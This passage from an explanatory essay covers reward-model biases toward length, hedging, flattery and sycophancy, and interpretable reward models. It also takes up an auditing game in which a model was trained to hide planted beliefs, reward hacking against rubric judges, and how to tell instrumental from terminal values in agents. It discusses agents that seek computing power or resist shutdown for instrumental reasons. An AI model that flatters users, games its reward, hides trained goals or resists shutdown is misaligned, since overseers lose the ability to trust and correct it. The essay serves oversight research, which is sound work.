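An ideal model would score 0% and 100%. The second column also tests additivity. If a model gave one fixed bonus for correctness and another for agreement, a correct suggestion would put both bonuses on the same answer, and the model would choose it every time. AllenAI's model nearly does this. The DeBERTa model switched away from about 40% of the correct answers when the user endorsed them, so the suggestion must have done more than add a bonus to the answer it named.

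People also like some of these attributes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers twice to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and compared models' choices with the majority vote of three people. Four reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the answer pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting, which people also preferred. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did. General-purpose language models used as judges chose them roughly 75–85% of the time, and people about 50%.

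Their examples show how hard it is to change only one attribute. To make an answer about exercise longer, the rewriter turned "strengthens muscles" into "muscular fortification through resistance training". If the longer answer scores higher, the jargon may be the cause. Rewriting twice removes this error only if the rewriter keeps the jargon when it shortens the answer.

Length and agreement are also hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which a detector trained to spot answers that exploit a reward for length also spotted answers that exploit a reward for agreement, and vice versa. When researchers trained a chatbot to exploit only one of these rewards, it also exploited the other more.

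### Whether the attributes interact

Fein and colleagues describe an ideal reward model as one that ranks correct and direct answers highest, followed by correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, and wrong and direct. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. This requires an interaction between correctness and hedging, because if the score were a sum of one term for each, hedging would have the same effect on correct and wrong answers.

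In the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, hedging lowered an answer's score whether or not the model could pick out the correct answer, as might be expected if the score were a sum of each attribute's contribution. They then took the average difference in activity between hedged and direct answers and projected it out of each model's final layer. After this edit, every model scored direct answers higher on questions where it could pick out the correct answer, and hedged answers higher on questions where it couldn't.

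This suggests that a large constant penalty had been hiding an interaction. Suppose hedging lowers the score by 4 points on questions a model gets right and by 2 points on those it gets wrong. Removing the average penalty of 3 leaves a penalty of 1 on the first kind of question and a gain of 1 on the second. Deleting activity can produce artifacts, so the edit may have created part of the effect. In a test that didn't rely on deletion, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers. If confidence had a fixed value, each model would give the same label the highest score on every question. In the unedited Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest-scoring label had a correlation of 0.350 with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation was 0.001.

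Fein and colleagues padded only the correct answers to the maths problems, so we can't tell from their results whether length raises scores only when an answer is correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* does cite evidence that the effect of length depends on content. Scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and the rise levels off after about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

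Editing the final layer worked well for length and hedging. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits and between 69.3% and 70.1% after. But Fein and colleagues couldn't edit the layer to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The effect of agreement also seems to vary between questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions that contained a misconception. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for a significant share of the questions, but not all.

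### Reward models that are sums by design

Some reward models are built as a sum of attribute scores, so the total doesn't have to be divided among the attributes afterwards. In ArmoRM, for example, a network is trained to predict people's ratings of named attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the weighted predictions are added up. This approach requires people to rate each attribute, and an investigator still can't see what raised the predicted rating for helpfulness.

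*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model that uses features the network has already learned. SARM keeps the first half of a language model and passes that half's activity through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The score is a weighted sum of the features' activities, as in the alarm for robot failures. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The table compares its accuracy on RewardBench 2 with that of other models.

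| Model | How it produces the score | Overall | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Named attributes | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | Ordinary reward model | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| SARM-4B | Sparse features | 73.6 | 68.5 |
| SARM-4B with a random encoder at the start | Features without the autoencoder's training | 68.4 | 65.7 |

A reward model whose score is a sum of features can therefore match an ordinary one on this benchmark, though SARM did slightly worse on factual questions. Two smaller versions of SARM scored only 62.5 and 64.2 overall.

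SARM's score divides exactly into contributions from its features, but interpreting those contributions requires knowing what each feature represents. GPT-4o named each feature after reading texts that activated it. The feature it called "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. Its examples include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so some of the apparent reward for ethics may be a reward for polite endings.

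Attributes can also interact before the features are summed, as with Byrnes's composite concepts. For example, a feature might be active only when an answer is both long and correct. Because SARM keeps only the most active features, adding a sentence can also displace an unrelated feature and remove its contribution to the score.

Features that seem to be about correctness are equally ambiguous. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a similar method on TruthfulQA, whose questions often invite a common misconception. Four of its ten most prominent features relate to judging whether a statement is correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another responds to "negation or disagreement". Such a feature can help a model choose true answers on TruthfulQA, because the true answer often contradicts a popular belief, but it may not help on other questions.

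Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started with named attributes instead. They turned the document Anthropic publishes on how its Claude models should behave into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored answers on each criterion and also ranked the answers. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of the criterion scores to the rankings.

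A single answer can't show whether a chatbot is being sycophantic, because it might have agreed with the user anyway. For sycophancy, the grader therefore also checked whether the substance changed in new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed. The fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and trained chatbots on the answers that the revised sum scored highest. The chatbots' answers then depended much less on the user's stated opinion, even on topics that weren't in the training data.

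This is a practical success for an overseer because an unwanted incentive showed up as one number that could be changed. But the weights describe the new sum, not any existing reward model. Like AlphaZero's piece weights, they also depend on the criteria listed and the answers used to fit them. On questions that set helpfulness against harm, two of the three versions agreed with ordinary reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another. The third agreed less often, and agreement was lower on the other tests.

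### Finding a preference that nobody listed

An investigator who tests only length, tone and agreement will miss any other attribute that raises the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to read two answers and suggest specific behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. It tests each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The explainer then learns from the suggestions that pass both tests. The table shows the pass rates for FsfairX, the reward model from the test with vowels and typos.

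| Source of the explanation | Passes when added | Passes when removed | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Best trained explainer | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Specific suggestions do much better than a fixed list, but more than half of the best explainer's suggestions still fail at least one test. He and colleagues rewrite each answer only once, so any general tidying would help a suggestion pass the addition test and make it fail the removal test. A suggestion might also fail the removal test because the better answer has other strengths that make up for the loss, as with the Director's airport.

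These pass rates don't show whether the explainer found the main reasons for a score, because nobody knows what those are. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a preference. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus to a judge's score for particular words, a certain format, phrases that offer blessings, or self-praise. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) plants a flattering phrase in a reward model's training data, then tests whether adding the phrase to worse answers lowers the model's accuracy.

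In a 2025 auditing game, investigators had to discover the planted material for themselves. Its designers trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, "even when this is completely inappropriate". They then trained it to hide these beliefs. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for what training changed in a model by comparing the scores the model gives to possible next words before and after training. The words it picked out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "AI", the theme that all 52 beliefs share.

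The method found some of the planted subjects, but not whether reward models were said to favour or penalise them. According to the planted beliefs, reward models favour chocolate in recipes and penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code, but the results list both simply as words. The game planted these beliefs in a chatbot, so it didn't test whether attribution can find a preference in a reward model's own scores.

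A more direct test would hide a bonus of known size in a reward model, such as 2 points for length when the answer is correct and none when it is wrong. Rewriting twice would give only the average bonus across correct and wrong answers. An investigator would find the true rule only by measuring the two groups separately, which they would try only if they suspected that correctness affected the bonus.

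## Telling concepts valued as means from concepts valued as ends

A critic, unlike a reward model, also counts later rewards, so it may score a concept highly either because the concept itself brings reward or because it leads to something that does. Philosophers call the first kind of value terminal and the second instrumental. The difference matters to an overseer because an agent that values computing power only for finishing its tasks should stop seeking more once it has enough.

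### The agent that collected too many keys

Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained an agent in a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and uses up one key to open each chest. It earned reward for opening chests but not for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

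In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests now and then. They think this was easier to learn than opening chests because an agent succeeds at it more often.

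They describe this behaviour without counting the surplus keys. Collecting those keys reduced the agent's discounted return only slightly, because its discount factor was 0.999 and a ten-step detour lowered the value of later chests by only about 1%.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game on a 13 × 13 grid. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents did badly in the test mazes until about 10% of the training mazes were of the test kind, whereas 2% had been enough in CoinRun. They also prove that a small share may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels penalise the wrong goal, an agent that pursues that goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may not remove a loss that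 small.

They also tried methods that select the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. When a program calculated this return exactly, the most flexible method worked at every share they tested, down to one maze in 100,000. When the method had to estimate it from the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the maze, it did worse than ordinary training. If the agent has never done well in a maze with few chests, its highest return there doesn't show how much better it could do.

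Collecting several keys early can be sensible if it lets the agent open later chests sooner, so an agent that picks up a key before it needs one may still be treating keys purely as means. This also makes the best return hard to calculate, even in this small game. The program compared up to 21,600 orders of collection for each maze.

### Why a critic's score hides the difference

An accurate critic's score equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average of its score for what comes next:

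V(now) = reward + γ × average V(next)

Suppose an agent earns no reward for picking up a key, but on the next step the key has a 0.8 probability of opening a chest worth 10. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent's critic scores picking up the key at 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. A second agent earns 7.2 for picking up the key and nothing for the chest, and its critic gives the same score. A third agent earns 3.6 for the key and 5 for the chest, and its critic also gives 3.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 7.2.

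None of the methods for dividing a score among concepts can separate these agents if the investigator applies them only to this one moment. Deleting the key lowers the score by 7.2 in each case. But the scores differ a moment later. Once the agent holds the key, the first critic gives 8, the second 0 and the third 4. Rearranging the equation gives the reward that a pair of scores implies:

reward = V(now) − γ × average V(next)

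For the first agent this is 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0, and for the second it is 7.2 − 0 = 7.2. An investigator who can track the critic's output over time can therefore find a difference between the agents that a single score doesn't show.

In practice, errors in the critic look like rewards. If the first critic scored a held key at 7 instead of 8, picking up the key would seem to earn 7.2 − 6.3 = 0.9. The calculation also requires the right average over what comes next, which may be hard to get for a plan the agent has never carried out.

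### Rewards that differ but produce the same behaviour

A reward for keys doesn't always make an agent want keys for themselves. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied potential-based reward shaping, a way to give an agent extra rewards that guide its learning without changing what it should do. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each time the agent moves from s to a new state s′, adds

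γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Suppose the potential is 5 while the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise. Picking up a key then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and using or losing it costs 5 on that step. The chest still pays 10. The plan's score is 4.5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 5) = 7.2, the same as before.

An agent can't keep the 4.5 by never using the key. Holding the key changes the reward by 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 on every step, and over an endless future the discounted total of these reductions is exactly 4.5, which cancels the gain.

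The same cancellation happens in general, because shaping lowers the value of every plan that starts from s by Φ(s) and so leaves their order unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the best behaviour whatever the environment's rules, and that any other kind of bonus that depends only on the agent's moves changes the best behaviour in some environment. For example, a bonus of 4.5 for each key, with no later deduction, would make surplus keys worth collecting.

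Shaping therefore limits what anyone can learn from behaviour. Two optimal agents whose rewards differ only by shaping behave alike in every maze, including mazes with too many keys. Inferring the reward from scores at two moments is also misleading here. The shaped critic gives a held key 8 − 5 = 3, so picking one up seems to bring a reward of 7.2 − 0.9 × 3 = 4.5. That figure is correct, but it leaves out the later penalty of 5. To find out whether the agent values the key for itself, an investigator has to add up the discounted rewards from the moment it picks up the key until the key is gone, leaving out the chest's 10 points. The sum is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

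Reward shaping preserves behaviour in every environment. A reward for collecting keys and a reward for opening chests, however, lead to similar behaviour only when keys are scarce, so tests in new mazes can tell them apart.

### Successor features

Another way to split a value is to forecast what will happen separately from how much each event is worth. Peter Dayan introduced the basic idea in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues developed it into successor features in 2017. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of each step, such as whether the agent picks up a key or opens a chest. The value is then

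V(s) = w₁ψ₁(s) + w₂ψ₂(s) + …

where each w is the reward for one feature and each ψ, a successor feature, is the expected discounted number of times that feature will occur.

Just before the agent picks up the key, ψ is 1 for keys and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for chests. Just afterwards, it is 0 for keys and 0.8 for chests. The first agent's scores of 7.2 and 8 therefore give two equations:

w₁ + 0.72w₂ = 7.2 and 0.8w₂ = 8

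The solution is 0 for keys and 10 for chests. The second agent's scores, 7.2 and 0, give 7.2 for keys and 0 for chests.

The method works here because the agent picks up the key and opens the chest at different times. It fails for features that always occur together, such as the coin and the end of the level during training in CoinRun, because they have the same ψ in every state. More generally, the scores determine the weights only if no feature's expected occurrence at each step is a fixed combination of the other features' expected occurrences.

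The list of features must also include everything that brings reward. With only keys and chests on the list, the shaped critic's scores of 7.2 and 3 give weights of 4.5 for keys and 3.75 for chests. These weights fit both scores but would wrongly predict that the agent wants surplus keys. The list needs a third feature, losing or using up a key, and the investigator then needs scores from at least one more kind of state.

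Successor features also suggest another explanation for the surplus keys. In training, a key always had a reward of 0 and usually led to a chest. An agent might have learned the right weights but forecast poorly, expecting the tenth key to lead to a chest when only three chests existed. It would then collect surplus keys by mistake, not because it valued them as ends. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also measured the agents' behavior, and such an agent's policy can conflict with its critic's value estimates, as it did at CoinRun's end wall.

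### Breaking the link, offering a surplus and watching the critic learn

The most direct test is to break the link between the means and the end. An investigator could lock the chests permanently and see whether the agent still collects keys. If it stops, it probably valued them as means. If it continues, it may value the keys themselves, or it may not understand that the chests are locked, for example because it has never seen a lock. The investigator therefore needs separate evidence that the agent understands the change. For example, it might stop walking up to the chests.

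Testing an agent by offering it more of the means than it can use avoids unfamiliar objects, but the test works only if the surplus is useless to the agent. If keys break 20% of the time, a spare key for a single chest worth 10 points adds as much as 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 points of expected reward before discounting. An agent that is unsure how many chests a maze contains also has reason to collect extra keys. Computing power and money are even harder to test this way, because an agent can nearly always find some later use for them.

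How far an agent will detour for surplus keys shows how much it wants them. With a discount factor of 0.999, walking 50 extra steps before opening a chest worth 10 points reduces the chest's discounted value by about 0.49 points. An agent that makes this detour for a useless key behaves as if the key were worth at least that much, while one that picks up only the keys on its path may not value them at all. Moving the key farther away would give a more precise figure, provided the agent understands how much the delay reduces its reward.

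For the three-concept critic, 4T + 2O + 6TR, resources add 6 points to a plan that already finishes its task, so those points can't reflect a better chance of finishing it. The critic might value resources because they help with later tasks, or it might value them as ends. An investigator could distinguish these explanations by having the critic score a plan for the agent's final task before a permanent shutdown. But if training never included such a plan, the score would be another extrapolation.

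A third approach is to keep training the critic after breaking the link. Suppose the agent still picks up keys, but the chest never opens and the key disappears on the next step. The table shows where each critic's scores start and where the score for picking up a key settles.

| Reward | Picking up a key | Holding a key | Picking up a key, after learning that the chest is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
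| 10 for the chest | 7.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 7.2 for the key | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 3.6 for the key, 5 for the chest | 7.2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 10 for the chest, with shaping | 7.2 | 3 | 0 |

The final score is the part that doesn't depend on the chest, and classifying by it correctly groups the shaped agent with the first one. But the decline can be slow, because the score for picking up a key follows the score for holding one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first agent's score takes 17 attempts to halve and 60 to fall below 0.1. The delay grows with the number of steps between the means and the end, so an investigator who stopped early could mistake a distant means for an end.

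This test measures what the reward supports. The trainers of a simple game already know this, so the test is more useful when the source of reward is partly hidden, as with a brain's innate drives or a learned reward model. Like retraining on new plans, the test changes the critic, so it shows how the agent would come to value keys, not how it will act today. An agent that plans with a world model might not need retraining, because it could work out before trying the key that a locked chest makes it useless.

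### Means and ends in language models' stated preferences

An investigator can describe the link between a means and an end to a language model in words. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility to each outcome. They usually asked each question ten times and varied the order of the options. To test whether the models valued some outcomes as means, they wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one scenario, the first starting state leads to the good final state 70% of the time, and the second leads to it 20% of the time.

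Suppose those starting states are working hard, which leads to a promotion with probability 0.7, and coasting, which leads to one with probability 0.2. If a model values the promotion at 10, missing it at 0, and work only as a means, then ignoring discounting, it should value working hard at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and coasting at 0.2 × 10 = 2. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the pair of final rewards that best reproduced the utilities of both starting states and both outcomes. They called the remaining error the instrumentality loss, and it fell substantially as models became more capable. The loss was much higher when they used unrealistic probabilities, under which hard work made promotion less likely.

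A low loss does not prove that a model values hard work only as a means. A model that likes hard work for its own sake, at 7 points, fits this scenario perfectly, just as a reward of 7.2 for a key matches the value of a key that leads to a chest. Fitting the rewards can also hide part of a terminal value. Suppose a model adds 2 points for the work itself, so that its utilities are 9, 2, 10 and 0. The rewards with the smallest squared error are about 10.9 for promotion and 0.2 for missing it. They predict 7.7 for hard work, which is an error of 1.3 rather than the full 2 points.

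The interpretation of the results with unrealistic probabilities depends on whether the models were given those probabilities. If the models' utilities stayed the same and only the formula changed, the results show that the utilities match how the world usually works, which could happen whether the models valued work as a means or as an end. If the models were told that hard work lowers the chance of promotion and still rated it highly, this would count against the claim that they valued work as a means. A stronger test would state the chance of promotion, p, in the question and vary it. With the same final outcomes, the utility of hard work should be 10p if it is valued only as a means, and any utility that remained when p was 0 would belong to the work itself.

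These utilities may also not describe stable goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages and after reading software logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes its preferences among countries.

A consistent ranking also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four subject areas and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, yet it reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues have some contrary evidence, since their largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions. But those answers are still statements about what a model would choose, so they don't show that it would work to bring the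 outcome about.

### Do instrumental goals limit themselves?

In a 2025 post, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that instrumental goals are a "different and friendlier" kind of thing than terminal goals. They imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake and who needs cocoa powder. This person won't smash the eggs or wreck the oven to get it, because the cake needs those too. Once the cake is finished, the person doesn't care what happens to the kitchen. So the goal of getting cocoa has limits that the goal of baking the cake lacks.

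The limits become broader when future needs are uncertain. A chef who bakes a cake to help a restaurant succeed in the long term doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, and so has reason to preserve ingredients and tools in general. Wentworth and Lorell suggest looking for ways to build an AI whose goals are all instrumental in this sense, with no terminal goal above them. They hope such an AI would avoid side effects and accept correction.

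If they are right, an overseer should be reassured to learn that an agent values computing power only as a means, because the agent should stop gaining it when the harm to its other aims exceeds the benefit. But these limits protect only what serves the agent's final goal. The baker spares the eggs needed for the cake, but would have no such reason to spare a neighbour's eggs. The agent also has an instrumental reason to resist being switched off if that would prevent it from reaching its goal.

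An agent may also need a very large amount of a resource before more of it stops being useful. Three keys are enough for three chests, but more computing power might always raise the chance of success slightly. An agent with a single ambitious goal could keep acquiring computing power and still value it only as a means. An AI without any terminal goal might avoid this, but it would need some other way to decide how much effort to put into each instrumental goal.

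The agent that collected surplus keys got no reward for keys, so it should have stopped when it had one for each chest. Either it had learned to value keys beyond the number it needed, or it failed to recognise when it had enough. An overseer can rely on the limits of an instrumental goal only if the agent keeps track of what the goal is for.

### Means that become ends

When training stops, a critic no longer updates its scores from experience. Suppose a critic has learned to give 7.2 to picking up any key. If its developers stop training it and the chests disappear, it will keep giving 7.2 unless it has learned that keys are useless without chests. The value came from the chests, but it now works like a value for keys themselves.

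Habits can have a similar effect. In 1982, Christopher Adams taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then gave them a drug that made them sick after eating the pellets. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less afterward, while rats that had earned 500 pressed it about as much as control rats. More training seems to have made pressing depend less on the value of the pellets. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried and failed to produce the same effect in people in five experiments. The rats' continued pressing doesn't prove that pressing had become an end. A rat that valued pressing for its own sake should walk some distance to reach the lever, whereas one that pressed out of habit might press only when the lever was in front of it.

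Designers may even want an agent to pursue a means as if it were an end. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Satinder Singh and others showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. They compare this to evolution, which gave people desires for food and love instead of a single desire to have as many descendants as possible.

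Byrnes's theory makes means and ends harder to tell apart. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he traces all valence back to innate drives, but he doesn't count the drives themselves as goals. Goals such as "get out of debt" or "reduce suffering" consist of learned concepts, which get their valence from experience. So even if someone sincerely regards reducing suffering as an end in itself, its valence for them came from something else, probably from social drives such as compassion.

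In Byrnes's account, opening Twitter can also gain valence just because it often leads to a "like" notification. The valence the brain stores for opening Twitter includes no information about where it came from. A person may remember the reason, but that memory belongs to their world model and could be wrong.

A means can therefore keep its valence for some time after its original purpose has gone. How long depends on the details of learning. Suppose two thoughts each have a valence of 6, each regularly leads to the other, and no drive intervenes. If the brain doesn't discount the next thought's valence, both stay at 6 indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes 1% of their valence, so their valence halves after about 69 updates.

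If Byrnes is right, nearly every learned valence came from something else, so its origin won't show whether a concept is valued as a means or an end. It is more useful to ask what would change the valence. A person who wants money only to pay off a debt should want it less once the debt is gone, while someone who has come to love money for its own sake will keep saving. The answer can change if an AI keeps learning, so an overseer would need to repeat the test.
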